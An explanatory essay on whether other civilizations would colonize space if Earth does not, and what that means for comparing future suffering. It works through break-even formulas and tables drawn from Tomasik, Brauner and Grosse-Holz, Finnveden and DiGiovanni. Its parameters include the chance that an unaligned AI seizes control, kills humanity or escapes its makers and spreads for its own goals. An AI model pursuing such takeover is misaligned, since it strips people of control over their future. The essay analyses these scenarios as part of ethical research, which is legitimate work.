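# Colonization by other civilizations as the baseline for comparing future suffering

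## The question and the two baselines

Space colonization means the spread of a civilization, or of its machines, to other planets and eventually to other galaxies. It matters more than almost anything else when comparing long-term futures by the suffering in them, because a civilization that spread widely would hold vastly more minds than one that stayed on Earth. For example, intelligence from Earth (humans' descendants, or AI) might spread over the next few billion years through the Laniakea Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, or it might never do so. Laniakea holds at least 100,000 galaxies, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, a study of how civilizations might divide up the universe. Which future has less suffering depends on what colonists from Earth would do with those galaxies and what would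 happen to the galaxies if the colonists never came.

If Earth does not expand into space, perhaps the resources it leaves unclaimed would stay unused, and not expanding would cause no suffering. This is the *empty-space baseline*, which writers on the subject often assume without saying so. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, are more open than most. Halfway through the essay, they say they have so far "tacitly assumed" an empty universe, and then they drop the assumption. They do so because even if colonization by humanity would be bad, we can infer that preventing it is good only if the alternative is worth roughly zero.

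The *replacement baseline* is the assumption that other colonizers take some or all of what Earth leaves. Staying at home then leaves any suffering the others cause in the galaxies they take, so the comparison requires estimating how much more or less suffering we would cause there. Similarly, declining to open a slaughterhouse on a plot of land helps animals a lot if the plot stays a meadow, but perhaps not at all if a competitor buys it.

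The replacement baseline does not imply that Earth should expand. Other civilizations might be kinder than humans' descendants, or might arrive so late that they could not reach most of the galaxies.

### Three outcomes

"Earth" here means today's civilization, its descendants, and the machines it builds. If this civilization expands, much depends on who is in charge, so there are three outcomes to compare.

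- *Aligned expansion*: AI that pursues what its human makers on reflection want runs the colonization.
- *Expansion by an unaligned AI*: a system with other goals has taken control and spreads for its own purposes, probably without any humans.
- *No expansion from Earth*: people die out, or stagnate for good, or decide to stay at home.

Human extinction is compatible with either of these. If an engineered virus kills everyone, Laniakea is left to any other civilization that reaches it. If an AI kills everyone and then launches probes, Earth has still expanded. Brauner and Grosse-Holz treat such an AI as one more alternative colonizer, alongside aliens, which makes sense because they ask about the value of human survival. For comparing suffering, it is cleaner to treat the AI separately, since it would start from the same place and at about the same time as human colonists, and would leave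 the same galaxies unavailable to anyone else.

### Why colonized space dominates the estimates

Space colonization matters mainly because of the number of minds it could create. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite published estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity could eventually colonize tens of millions of galaxies. They point out that if even a small fraction of those minds lived in hellish conditions, the total suffering would far exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that colonization does not seem very unlikely if humanity survives, and conclude that nearly all the expected value or disvalue of a future with humanity lies in scenarios where humanity colonizes space.

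In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (begun in 2011), Brian Tomasik gives a physical reason for the same conclusion. Life on a planet's surface captures a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilization that harvested more of it could run orders of magnitude more computation than biology does, and total suffering would increase unless suffering were extremely rare in that computation. Tomasik expects this to hold even if every reachable planet already had suffering wild animals and the colonists were committed to helping them.

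As for what the suffering would consist of, Tomasik's main candidates are these:

- *Simulated minds.* A superintelligence that wanted to know what sorts of aliens exist might simulate evolution on huge numbers of planets, including animals that die painfully soon after birth. One preparing for a war might simulate the battles, in enough detail that the simulated fighters have experiences.
- *Sentient processes run as tools.* Some useful algorithms, perhaps ones that learn from reward and punishment, may resemble the machinery of pain in animal brains closely enough to count as suffering. Tomasik calls them suffering subroutines, and expects that profit and power could take precedence over pity in deciding whether to run them.
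- *Wild animals.* Colonists might make other planets habitable and stock them, or send out capsules of microbes to seed life across the galaxy.

Animals may well matter least of these sources of suffering. Tomasik notes that terraforming a planet would take at least thousands of years, while human-level digital intelligence should arrive within a few hundred and would not need breathable air. The estimates therefore depend mostly on whether software can suffer. If it can't, they include only the biological life that colonists bring with them and are much smaller.

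An unaligned AI would not obviously avoid any of this. The stock example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it were clever enough to take over the world, it would presumably also do science, which might include experiments on sentient creatures, and it would need many intelligent robots to run its mines and factories. Brauner and Grosse-Holz likewise expect that it might create many digital minds as instruments, and would probably not care how they fared.

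Aligned AI wouldn't guarantee less suffering either. People may, on reflection, want wilderness on other planets or lifelike simulations of history, and an AI that does what they want would create the suffering these involve. Tomasik guessed that there is about a 70% chance that colonization by humans or post-humans would cause more suffering than it reduces. The other 30% includes possibilities such as what the philosopher David Pearce calls cosmic rescue missions, in which probes relieve the suffering of wild animals on alien worlds. Tomasik has doubts about these missions because nobody has found any aliens, most aliens might be something like bacteria, and environmentalists might object to the interference.

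### Judging futures by their suffering

Tomasik's 70% leaves happiness out. For many readers that will seem an odd way to judge a future, so it needs some explanation.

A *suffering-focused view* gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) uses "suffering-focused ethics" as an umbrella term and says that most of the views it covers are pluralistic, meaning that they hold other things to matter morally too. People hold such views for different reasons. Some think it is more important to help people who exist than to add new happy people. In Sotala and Gloor's example, they would rather help a million people in pain than create ten million happy people. Others believe that no amount of pleasure can make up for torture. Still others accept the old idea, found in Epicureanism and Buddhism, that happiness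 is the absence of suffering. Simon Knutsson and Magnus Vinding note that some of the main strands of Buddhist ethics give special priority to reducing suffering.

On the strongest of these views, colonization can look bad even if life in space is much better on average than life today, because more beings means more total suffering and the extra happiness counts for little.

This has annoyed supporters of space settlement. *The nutshell kings* (2022), a paper defending settlement, complains that Tomasik and others base their case on negative utilitarianism (roughly, the view that only minimizing suffering matters), and calls it dishonest to play down the fact that deontologists, virtue ethicists and others need not agree. The complaint is fair up to a point, since nobody outside the suffering-focused camp has to accept that the future with the least suffering is the best one. But people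 can want to know how much suffering a future contains without believing that nothing else matters, and Sotala and Gloor argue that any value system that gives weight to preventing suffering has at least some interest in avoiding it on an astronomical scale. These value systems disagree about how much to sacrifice to prevent suffering, for instance when a measure that reduces it also makes extinction more likely.

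A classical utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering equally, will therefore want to count good lives as well as suffering. On the empty-space baseline, staying at home then looks like an enormous loss, since 100,000 galaxies' worth of good lives never happen. On the replacement baseline, other beings may live some of those lives anyway.

### Who else might come

Aliens are the obvious replacements. They might exist already or evolve later, but they matter here only if they become an *expanding civilization*, one that spreads between galaxies and uses what it reaches. The economist Robin Hanson calls such civilizations "grabby". The galaxies at stake are those in the *reachable universe*, the region that probes leaving Earth now could eventually reach. This region is limited because the expansion of the universe carries more distant galaxies away too fast for any probe to catch.

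The colonizers of Laniakea might be AIs whose goals have little to do with the aliens that built them. If humans can lose control of their AI, so can other species, and in one of his calculations Tomasik assumes that aliens are exactly as likely to do so.

A replacement civilization could also evolve on Earth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that if humans died out, some other animals would probably survive, and one of them might develop a technological civilization in the hundreds of millions of years that remain. Such a species counts as one of the "other civilizations" here.

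Five quantities are enough to set out the comparison:

- *s*, the replacement share, is the expected fraction of the resources Earth would have claimed that others claim if Earth does not.
- *h* is the expected suffering per unit of resources under aligned control from Earth.
- *u* is the expected suffering per unit of resources under an unaligned AI from Earth.
- *a* is the expected suffering per unit of resources under other colonizers.
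- *q* is the chance that, if Earth-originating intelligence expands, an unaligned AI runs the expansion.

The densities *h*, *u* and *a* are positive numbers, so larger values are worse. *a* is an average over different kinds of colonizers, including civilizations that kept control of their AI and AIs that escaped their makers' control. *s* combines the chance that any colonizers come with the share of galaxies they would take. If there were a 50% chance that aliens would eventually take 80% of the galaxies, and otherwise none would come, *s* would be 0.4.

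For each unit of resources that Earth could have claimed, aligned expansion then brings *h* of suffering, expansion by an unaligned AI brings *u*, and no expansion brings *s* × *a*. The empty-space baseline sets *s* to zero, so how cruel or kind other civilizations are makes no difference. If *s* is above zero, someone who thinks colonization from Earth would be terrible still has to ask whether colonization by other civilizations, measured by *a*, would be worse.

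### Who raised the question

The worry that space might not be empty predates these calculations. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that altruists should above all prevent the extinction of intelligent life, because without it so much potential value in space would go to waste. A blogger who signs as Peter (2007) agreed that the paper was good in a post named after it, *Astronomical Waste*. The post also warned that people who have not thought carefully may overestimate the chance that intelligent life already occupies most of the universe.

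Tomasik seems to have been the first to work through what replacement means for suffering. He began his essay in December 2011, after a question from Rob Wiblin, and kept revising it until July 2019. He gives no date for the passage on aliens, so he may have added it after 2011. Later writers sometimes date it to 2015.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz published their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum on 9 December 2018. In 2019 Lukas Finnveden addressed the other half of the problem, how common expanding civilizations are. Finnveden only briefly discussed how to value them compared with Earth's, and called that question very unclear. If there are no objective moral truths, humans have some reason to expect less value from aliens, since other humans are more likely to share their values. But goals might also converge to some extent, which would weaken the point. In a 2021 reply to Brauner and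 Grosse-Holz, Anthony DiGiovanni wrote that any comparison between humans and aliens extrapolates from a sample of one. Tristan Cook's model for the Center on Long-Term Risk followed in 2022, building on work by Hanson and colleagues and by the physicist S. Jay Olson.

Even so, an empty universe remained a common working assumption. In 2023, William MacAskill pressed Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on existential risk, on this point. Ord answered that he had not addressed alien civilizations explicitly, partly because he thought we are more likely to be alone in the part of the universe we can affect. In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Maxime Riché (2025) collected that exchange and most of the earlier discussions, and complained that they tended to stop after a few arguments.

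Riché has also stated the replacement idea more explicitly than anyone so far. The Civ-Saturation Hypothesis is that, when making decisions, we should assume that spacefaring civilizations will claim most of the resources in question whether or not humanity becomes one of them. In the notation above, this means that *s* is more than a half. The Civ-Similarity Hypothesis is that humanity's civilization would produce about as much utility per unit of resources as the others would. Riché's "utility" includes happiness, so this claim is broader than saying that *a* is close to the average of *h* and *u*. If both hypotheses are true, whether Earth's civilization expands would matter much less than how well it behaves if it does. In February 2025 Riché was looking for funding to find out whether they are true.

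## When replacement makes Earth's expansion the lesser harm

A unit of resources that Earth claims brings *h* of suffering under aligned control or *u* under an unaligned AI, and the chance of the latter is *q*. If Earth stays at home, the same unit brings an expected *s* × *a*. So expansion from Earth causes less suffering only if

*q* × *u* + (1 − *q*) × *h* < *s* × *a*

This is the break-even condition. Its left-hand side is the average suffering density of an expansion from Earth, or *e*, so we can also write the condition as *e* < *s* × *a*.

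On the empty-space baseline, the right-hand side is zero, so the condition cannot hold, however compassionate humans' descendants turn out to be. With replacement it can hold, but only if others are worse on average than whatever comes from Earth, because *s* cannot exceed one. The closer *a* is to *e*, the larger *s* must be. If *a* is twice *e*, *s* must be above a half, and if *a* is only 10% larger than *e*, *s* must be above about 0.91.

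Writing the same condition as *a* − *e* > (1 − *s*) × *a* makes the trade-off easier to see. The left-hand side is how much less suffering Earth's colonists would cause per unit of resources than other colonizers would. The right-hand side is the suffering avoided by staying at home because nobody would colonize some of the galaxies.

Both *s* and *a* should be averaged over resources rather than over scenarios. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of alien colonizer. The gentle kind would take 20% of the galaxies and cause 0.5 units of suffering per unit of resources, and the harsh kind would take 80% and cause 2. Then *a* is 1.7, not the plain average of 1.25, because the harsh kind would take most of the resources. Similarly, suppose the universe is equally likely to be crowded or empty. If it is crowded, Earth could claim only 10 galaxies, and others would take all of them if Earth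 didn't. If it is empty, Earth could claim 90, and nobody else would come. Then *s* is 0.1, not 0.5, because 90 of every 100 galaxies that Earth might claim would otherwise stay unused.

The condition also depends on the *first-arrival rule*, the modelling assumption that whoever reaches a region first keeps it. Without that rule, Earth's colonists might fight or bargain with the latecomers, and either would change the amount of suffering.

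### Tomasik's numbers

Tomasik assumes for the sake of argument that aliens would cause 1 unit of suffering if they colonized the region, and that colonists with human values would cause 0.5. If human values were certain to prevail, *q* would be zero, and expansion from Earth would cause less suffering as long as *s* was above 0.5.

But human values might not prevail, because an AI might replace humans or competition might gradually distort compassionate values beyond recognition. Tomasik covers both possibilities with a single probability, which is somewhat broader than *q*. In either case, Tomasik supposes the colonists would be as bad as random aliens, so *u* is 1. With *q* at 0.5, the average for Earth is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and *s* must exceed 0.75.

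Tomasik suspects that 0.5 is too low for *q* because one dominant power on Earth has so often displaced another. With these densities the threshold is 0.5 + 0.5*q*, so it rises to 0.9 if *q* is 0.8. If human values had no chance, expansion could never be the lesser harm, because Earth's colonists would be no better than the aliens they kept out.

Tomasik found it hard to defend a probability above 75% that aliens would come, given how little anyone knows about the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens) and the Great Filter (whatever stops most planets from producing a colonizing civilization). He also linked to an argument that the probability is quite high. The probability that aliens come is only an upper limit on *s*. If they were certain to come, but so late that they could take just 60% of the galaxies, *s* would be 0.6, and staying at home would still be the better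 choice in Tomasik's second example.

The threshold of 0.75 means requiring three-to-one odds of replacement. For each unit of resources, expansion adds 0.75 units of suffering if nobody else would ever come, and prevents 0.25 if others would certainly take everything. Expanding in the first case is therefore three times as bad a mistake as holding back in the second. *Ranking explanations of the Fermi paradox*, an essay on Tomasik's website Reducing Suffering, credits Rob Wiblin with the more general point that our choices may matter much more if aliens are rare. In that case, whether humans colonize could determine whether the universe is mostly free of suffering or dense with it, whereas if aliens are common, someone else might colonize anyway.

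Tomasik mentions two other complications, both of which favour staying at home. The first is that some people have suggested giving an AI from Earth the values of alien civilizations. That would remove the assumed advantage of human values, so *s* would have to exceed one for Earth's expansion to be the lesser harm. The second is that humans and aliens may reason alike. If humans decide against colonizing, or fail to, that is slight evidence that other civilizations in a similar position will do the same, so *s* would be a little lower in the cases where Earth stays at home. Tomasik thinks this effect is probably weak.

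The calculation is a main reason he remains unsure whether colonization from Earth would increase suffering. He allows that aliens might cause less suffering than humans' descendants would.

### Why a worse unaligned AI raises the bar

The first two versions of the calculation assume that aliens cause 1 unit of suffering whatever happens to their technology. In a third version, Tomasik supposes that aliens lose control of their AI as often as humans do, and that an escaped alien AI causes as much suffering as one from Earth. Aliens who keep control still cause 1 unit. With *q* at 0.5 for both humans and aliens, *e* is 0.5*u* + 0.25 and *a* is 0.5*u* + 0.5, so the threshold for *s* is (*u* + 0.5)/(*u* + 1).

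| Suffering density under an unaligned AI (*u*) | Share needed if aliens always cause 1 unit | Share needed if aliens lose control half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | no share is enough | 0.83 |
| 10 | no share is enough | 0.95 |

In the middle column, only humans can lose control of their AI, so a worse AI makes expansion from Earth worse but does not change the alternative. Once *u* reaches 1.5, Earth's average is as high as the aliens', so expansion cannot be the lesser harm.

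In the last column the bar rises for a different reason. A worse AI now makes both options worse, which increases the benefit of leaving galaxies empty but doesn't change the advantage of Earth's colonists over aliens. That advantage comes entirely from the half of cases in which each side keeps control, where humans cause 0.5 units and aliens 1, so it averages 0.25. Suppose others would take 90% of what Earth leaves. If *u* is 1, then *a* is 1, and the empty tenth saves 0.1 units, which is less than 0.25, so expansion is the lesser harm. If *u* is 10, then *a* is 5.5, and the empty tenth saves 0.55 units, so staying at home is the lesser harm.

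Because *u* is an average, rare outcomes can raise it a lot. If an unaligned AI would usually be no worse than a typical alien civilization, but had a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing 900 times as much suffering, *u* would be close to 10. The bottom of the table is therefore the relevant part for anyone who thinks that rare, terrible outcomes make up most of the expected suffering.

When *u* is 10, however, the answer depends heavily on the assumption that aliens lose control as often as humans. With *q* at 0.5 for Earth, *e* is 5.25. If aliens lost control only 40% of the time, *a* would be 4.6 and no value of *s* could make expansion from Earth the lesser harm, even though aliens who kept control would be twice as bad as humans who did. If aliens lost control 60% of the time, *a* would be 6.4 and the threshold for *s* would fall to 0.82. So if an unaligned AI is much worse than any other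 outcome, a modest difference in how often civilizations lose control matters more than the difference in their compassion.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz raise this possibility in a footnote. Humans might be worse at coordinating than, say, a species of intelligent ants, and so more likely to build an AI they couldn't control. That AI might be worse than a civilization of ants. They don't pursue the idea because they think it needs very specific judgements that are unlikely to be robust. That is a fair objection to the ant example, but assuming equal rates is also a specific judgement, and the calculation is just as sensitive to it.

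### Brauner and Grosse-Holz's derivation

Brauner and Grosse-Holz ask how the possibility of other colonizers should change someone's opinion about preventing human extinction. They count happiness and anything else worth having as value, and suffering and other bad things as disvalue.

In their example, Ana thinks that colonization by humanity would be bad overall, and Chris thinks it would be good. Both expect other colonizers to be worse than humanity, because they think that what we would value after careful reflection probably depends partly on human culture and the human brain. Ana originally assumed that nothing would follow human extinction, and gave that outcome a value of zero. Now that she expects other colonizers, she thinks extinction would lead to something bad, so preventing it looks less harmful to her than it did. Chris has more reason than before to prevent extinction if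 the replacements would be bad, and less if they would be good but not as good as humans. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that pessimists about the future should change their minds more than optimists.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz derive this using three parameters. The first, *p*, is the probability that a non-human civilization eventually colonizes space if humanity goes extinct. They allow for scaling *p* down because late colonizers reach less, which makes it the same as *s*. The second, *r*, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much worse the others' ratio of value to disvalue is than humanity's. The third, which they call *a*, is the total amount of value and disvalue that the others create, as a fraction of humanity's total. It is called *k* here to avoid a clash with the suffering density. It also lies between 0 and 1, and it is below 1 because alien goals may have little to do with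 anything we care about, good or bad.

Let *V* and *D* be the value and disvalue that humanity would create by colonizing space, and let *ρ* be *V*/*D*. The others' total is *k*(*V* + *D*) and their ratio of value to disvalue is *rρ*. It follows that

value of human extinction = *s* × *k* × (*V* + *D*) × (*rρ* − 1)/(*rρ* + 1)

The sign of extinction's value depends on whether *rρ* is above or below 1. Pessimists believe that *ρ* is below 1, so *rρ* is also below 1 and extinction has a negative value. For optimists, *rρ* could be on either side of 1.

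Setting *s*, *k* and *r* to 0.5 each illustrates how large the change is. The last row adds someone who is only slightly pessimistic.

| | Value and disvalue if humanity colonizes | Net value if humanity colonizes | Net value if others colonize | Net value of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 and 2 | −1 | −0.9 | −0.45 |
| Chris | 2 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A mild pessimist | 0.9 and 1 | −0.1 | −0.36 | −0.18 |

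Ana changes her mind a lot, from thinking that humanity's survival makes things worse by 1 unit to thinking it makes them worse by 0.55. Chris doesn't change his mind at all. That fits Brauner and Grosse-Holz's claim about who should update most, but Ana still prefers extinction to survival. She would even if *s* were 1, since other civilizations would then create −0.9 units and humanity −1. The mild pessimist does come to prefer survival, because it makes things worse by only 0.1 units, while extinction makes them worse by 0.18.

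The derivation makes extinction look worse to every pessimist, but it doesn't show that survival is better. That depends on the sizes of the parameters, which have to be more extreme the more pessimistic someone is. Even if other civilizations created no value, so that *r* was zero, *s* × *k* would have to exceed (1 − *ρ*)/(1 + *ρ*) for survival to be better. That threshold is a third for Ana, but 0.82 for someone who expects ten times as much disvalue as value from humanity. If humanity's future contains no value, *ρ* is zero, and extinction can at most be as bad as survival, which requires *s* and *k* both to be 1. Using their own rough estimates of the parameters, Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that pessimists should move considerably toward a less negative view of preventing extinction, and optimists should moderately lower their estimate of its value. They add that someone torn equally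 between optimism and pessimism should end up with a more favorable view of preventing extinction.

The claim that other colonizers have a worse ratio is open to dispute. Several people who read an early draft told Brauner and Grosse-Holz that they didn't expect their considered values to depend on being human. For them, *r* and *k* might both be close to 1. A pessimist with this view would expect other colonizers to do as much harm as humans would with whatever they took. Replacement would make the decision less important to this pessimist, who would still prefer extinction unless *s* was also 1.

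### The same derivation for suffering alone

Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that optimists and pessimists would rank possible futures in the same order and disagree only about which ones are better than nothing. This isn't always true. A classical utilitarian would prefer a future with 10 units of happiness and 2 of suffering to one with a single unit of each, while someone who counts only suffering would prefer the latter.

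The derivation still works for suffering alone if *ρ* means the ratio of happiness to suffering on some neutral scale, with other goods and harms left out. The others' suffering is then their total divided by 1 + *rρ*. Dividing that by humanity's suffering gives

others' suffering ÷ humanity's suffering = *k*(1 + *ρ*)/(1 + *rρ*)

Brauner and Grosse-Holz's definition of colonization by humanity includes cases in which humans have lost control to an AI. The ratio therefore corresponds to *a*/*e* in the break-even condition, and *s* must be greater than one divided by the ratio.

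Suppose humanity's future would hold ten times as much happiness as suffering, and that the others' total is half of humanity's.

| | Happiness | Suffering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Others, if *r* = 0.1 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 5.5 |
| Others, if *r* = 0.5 | 4.58 | 0.92 | 5.5 |

If *r* is 0.1, others cause 2.75 times as much suffering as humanity, and expansion from Earth is the lesser harm as long as *s* is above 0.36. If *r* is 0.5, others cause about 0.92 times as much suffering as humanity, so no value of *s* makes expansion better, even though their ratio of happiness to suffering is only half as good as humanity's. The two cause equal suffering when *r* is 0.45. Someone who wants to minimize suffering therefore can't favor expansion just because they believe aliens would have a worse ratio, since aliens might also produce less happiness and suffering in total.

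Oddly, the more happiness humanity's future would contain, the more suffering the formula assigns to other civilizations. If *ρ* is 1 and *k* is 0.5, they can never cause more suffering than humanity, however small *r* is. If *ρ* is 10 instead, they can cause up to 5.5 times as much. This happens because the formula sets their combined happiness and suffering at a fixed fraction of humanity's. Adding happiness to humanity's future therefore raises their total too, and if they are bad at producing happiness, the increase has to be mostly suffering.

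But there is no reason why it should. Resources that humans would have spent on happy lives might go to machinery with no experiences, which would leave the others' suffering the same and lower *k*. Brauner and Grosse-Holz similarly argue that alien colonization would often be close to neutral, but their derivation is meant to compare net value, for which the problem matters less. For suffering alone, it seems better to estimate the two densities directly than to infer one from how happy humans' descendants might be.

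### Relief of suffering that already exists

Even without other colonizers, expansion from Earth might reduce suffering if the universe already contains suffering that the colonists could relieve. The break-even condition omits this effect because it counts only suffering that colonizers cause. Brauner and Grosse-Holz made a rough estimate of the effect, describing the inputs as wild guesses.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz put a 20% probability on our discovering, with more knowledge and reflection, that the universe is already full of beings or things that matter morally. They suppose that future altruists would then spend a quarter of their resources on relieving existing harm. They also suppose that colonists would spend 40 times as many resources on aims that we would share after reflection as on the opposite aims. Of the resources spent on these two kinds of aims, about 2.5% would create new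 harm, and an expected 20% × 25% × 97.5%, or about 5%, would relieve existing harm. On a view that counts only harm, humanity would relieve about twice as much as it created. They call this an upper bound because the colonists might run out of existing harm to relieve.

In the 2021 reply to them, Anthony DiGiovanni accepted every step except the 40 to 1 ratio, and thought that 10 to 1 was the most anyone could justify. DiGiovanni's reason was that beings who spread through space will probably tend to favour more life, so even well-meant efforts to help alien creatures might increase their numbers and their suffering. At 10 to 1, creation takes about 9% of the resources and relief about 4.5%, which reverses the conclusion. The two are equal at 20 to 1.

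A larger problem with the estimate is that it counts new suffering only when someone creates it deliberately. Most of the suffering Tomasik worries about is a by-product. Someone could run a simulation for science, or a suffering subroutine for profit, without wanting anyone to suffer. If such by-products caused as much harm as using another 2.5% of the resources to create suffering deliberately, the advantage would be gone.

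### DiGiovanni's and Finnveden's thresholds

DiGiovanni's 2021 reply also contains the most compact version of the break-even condition. Let *x* be the factor by which colonization by non-humans is worse than colonization by humans, and *p* the probability that non-humans colonize space if humans go extinct. Someone who thinks human colonization would be bad, but wants to prevent extinction because the alternative is worse, has to believe *x* is greater than 1/*p*.

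For suffering, *x* is *a*/*e* and *p* replaces *s*, so this is the same condition with both sides divided by *e* and by the share. In Tomasik's first example, *x* is 2, so *p* must be above 0.5. In his second, *x* is 1.33, so *p* must be above 0.75. If the chance of other colonizers is only 10%, they must be more than ten times as bad for Earth's expansion to be the lesser harm.

DiGiovanni doubted that the evidence supports even this much. His estimate of *p* was only a guess, because some arguments suggest that life like ours is extremely rare, while models such as Robin Hanson's and Lukas Finnveden's predict a high probability. His only evidence about *x* came from humanity. He thought nobody had good enough grounds for saying that the condition holds, though he didn't argue that it fails. He also noted that Brauner and Grosse-Holz hadn't claimed that it holds.

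He also pointed out that the condition is somewhat too lenient. Leaving AI aside, any new colonizers from Earth would presumably need millions of years to evolve, and alien colonizers might need billions. By then, the expansion of the universe would have put many galaxies out of reach. Suppose there is an 80% chance that others come, but they would reach only half of what Earth could have claimed. Then *s* is 0.4, and they need to be more than 2.5 times as bad, rather than the 1.25 times implied by the probability alone.

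Finnveden's threshold, published in 2019, takes account of this because it starts from a share of space. He wrote that if colonization from Earth is bad and colonization by aliens is worse, displacing aliens could make Earth's colonization good on balance, provided that alien colonization is more than 1.4 times as bad. He also wrote in his summary that other civilizations would eventually reach around 70% of the space that Earth's colonists would find empty. The threshold is again the break-even condition, since 1/0.7 is about 1.43. His main estimate of the share is 64%, which gives a threshold of 1.56. It comes from simulating how civilizations spread and giving extra weight to universes with many of them. Varying his assumptions moved the share between roughly 50% and 80%, which corresponds to thresholds between 2 and 1.25.

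Nobody can estimate *x* to within about 10%, so the difference between 1.4 and 1.56 doesn't matter in practice. If Finnveden's model is roughly right, replacements probably wouldn't have to be many times worse than Earth's colonists for Earth's expansion to be the lesser harm. At a share of 64%, Tomasik's first pair of densities, with aliens twice as bad as humans, would comfortably meet the condition. His second pair wouldn't, because a 50% chance of losing control to something as bad as the aliens lowers *x* to 1.33.

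Finnveden framed the comparison in terms of value, so it also applies for people who care about happiness. The net benefit of Earth's colonists taking a unit of space is the value of what they would do with it, minus the value of what aliens would do with it multiplied by the share of such space that aliens would otherwise colonize, here 64%. If both would produce equally good futures, expansion from Earth is worth only 36% of what it would be worth without aliens. If aliens would do as much harm as humans do good, it is worth 164%. A classical utilitarian who expects good futures from both will therefore still favor expansion, and someone who counts only suffering and thinks humans and aliens would be equally bad will still oppose it, but both have less at stake than they would without aliens.

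### When the inputs are too vague

One could multiply best guesses for *s* and *x* and check whether the result is above 1. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues against settling such questions with a single set of guesses. Nobody has thought of many of the relevant possibilities, and the known ones may be biased toward ideas that are interesting or make action look worthwhile. "Human space colonization" also covers so many different futures that giving it one precise value is arbitrary. For example, he considers it unclear whether colonization by humans would be better than colonization by a misaligned AI, especially given how each might interact with alien civilizations.

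DiGiovanni proposes using a set of reasonable probability estimates and calling one option better than another only if it comes out ahead on every estimate. Suppose *s* could reasonably be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, and *x* anywhere from 0.7 to 3. Their product then ranges from 0.21 to 2.4. The midpoints, 0.55 and 1.85, give 1.02, just above the break-even point of 1. It would be strange to base a decision about 100,000 galaxies on so small a margin. Under DiGiovanni's rule, neither option counts as better, because the range includes values on both sides of 1.

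The obvious worry about the rule is that hardly anything would pass it. DiGiovanni quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who think no plausible amount of imprecision would undermine the case for focusing on the long-term future. DiGiovanni replies that they greatly underestimate how easily attempts to improve that future could backfire.

Even under this strict rule, anyone confident that other colonizers would be no worse than an expansion from Earth can conclude that expansion is not the lesser harm, without knowing anything about *s*. So can anyone confident that almost nobody else would come, unless they think the few who did might be enormously worse. To conclude that expansion is the lesser harm, one has to be fairly confident about both *s* and *x*.

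## What replacement changes between aligned and unaligned futures

The break-even condition compares expansion from Earth with no expansion. Someone working on AI alignment instead compares colonization guided by humans' considered values with colonization run by an unaligned AI. If both kinds of colonist would claim the same galaxies, aliens don't affect this second comparison.

Suppose that an aligned civilization and an unaligned AI would each claim the same 90 galaxies out of 100. Aligned expansion then brings 90*h* of suffering, plus 10 × *s* × *a* from aliens who take some of the other ten. Unaligned expansion brings 90*u*, plus the same 10 × *s* × *a*. Subtracting the first total from the second leaves 90(*u* − *h*), or *u* − *h* per galaxy claimed. How common or cruel aliens are doesn't affect this difference, because they do the same things in the same ten galaxies either way.

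The table below gives the suffering per unit of resources that Earth could claim. It uses Tomasik's densities of 0.5 for human values and 1 for an unaligned AI, and Finnveden's main estimate of 64% for *s*.

| | Nobody else comes | Others take 64% and cause 1 unit | Others take 64% and cause 2 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned expansion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expansion by an unaligned AI | 1 | 1 | 1 |
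| No expansion from Earth | 0 | 0.64 | 1.28 |

From left to right, staying at home goes from the best outcome to the worst, while the gap between the first two rows stays at 0.5. The same is true for people who count happiness, if we replace suffering with net value. Whether *u* exceeds *h* is disputed, and considering aliens doesn't help settle it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that on nearly all moral views, colonization inspired by human values would be preferable to colonization by an AI with arbitrary ones. Tomasik thinks some unaligned AIs might cause significantly more suffering than a friendly AI, and others less.

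If people gave an AI from Earth the values of alien civilizations, as has been suggested, it would be unaligned in the sense used here. Tomasik assumes it would be as bad as colonization by the aliens themselves, so its density of suffering would be *a*. It would therefore cause *a* − *h* more suffering per galaxy than an aligned civilization, including in galaxies that no aliens would have reached.

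An ordinary unaligned AI needn't resemble aliens. Riché argues in an Effective Altruism Forum comment that misaligned AIs and alien civilizations come from different distributions, so releasing a misaligned AI isn't equivalent to letting aliens take over. The examples below set *u* and *a* both to 1 only to keep the arithmetic simple.

The cancellation also requires *h* and *u* to be the same whether or not there are aliens. Tomasik mentions a suggestion by Caspar Oesterheld that might undermine this. Even an AI in sole control of Earth could face competition from aliens, and might respond by quickly building more powerful successors whose goals it couldn't fully check. An aligned AI would then risk losing the values that made it aligned, so *h* would move toward *u*. An unaligned AI could lose its goals in the same way, but if they were already arbitrary, swapping them for other arbitrary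 goals might not change the expected suffering much. In that case, competition would narrow the gap between the two futures even if aliens took no galaxies from either.

### When the shares differ

Let *e_h* be the share of the resources within Earth's reach that an aligned civilization would claim, and *e_u* the share that an unaligned AI would claim. (These are shares of resources, unlike *e* in the break-even condition, which was a density.) Others take a fraction *s* of whatever is left. The aligned future then contains *e_h* × *h* + (1 − *e_h*) × *s* × *a* of suffering, and the unaligned future contains *e_u* × *u* + (1 − *e_u*) × *s* × *a*. Subtracting the first from the second gives

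extra suffering in the unaligned future = *e_u* × *u* − *e_h* × *h* − (*e_u* − *e_h*) × *s* × *a*

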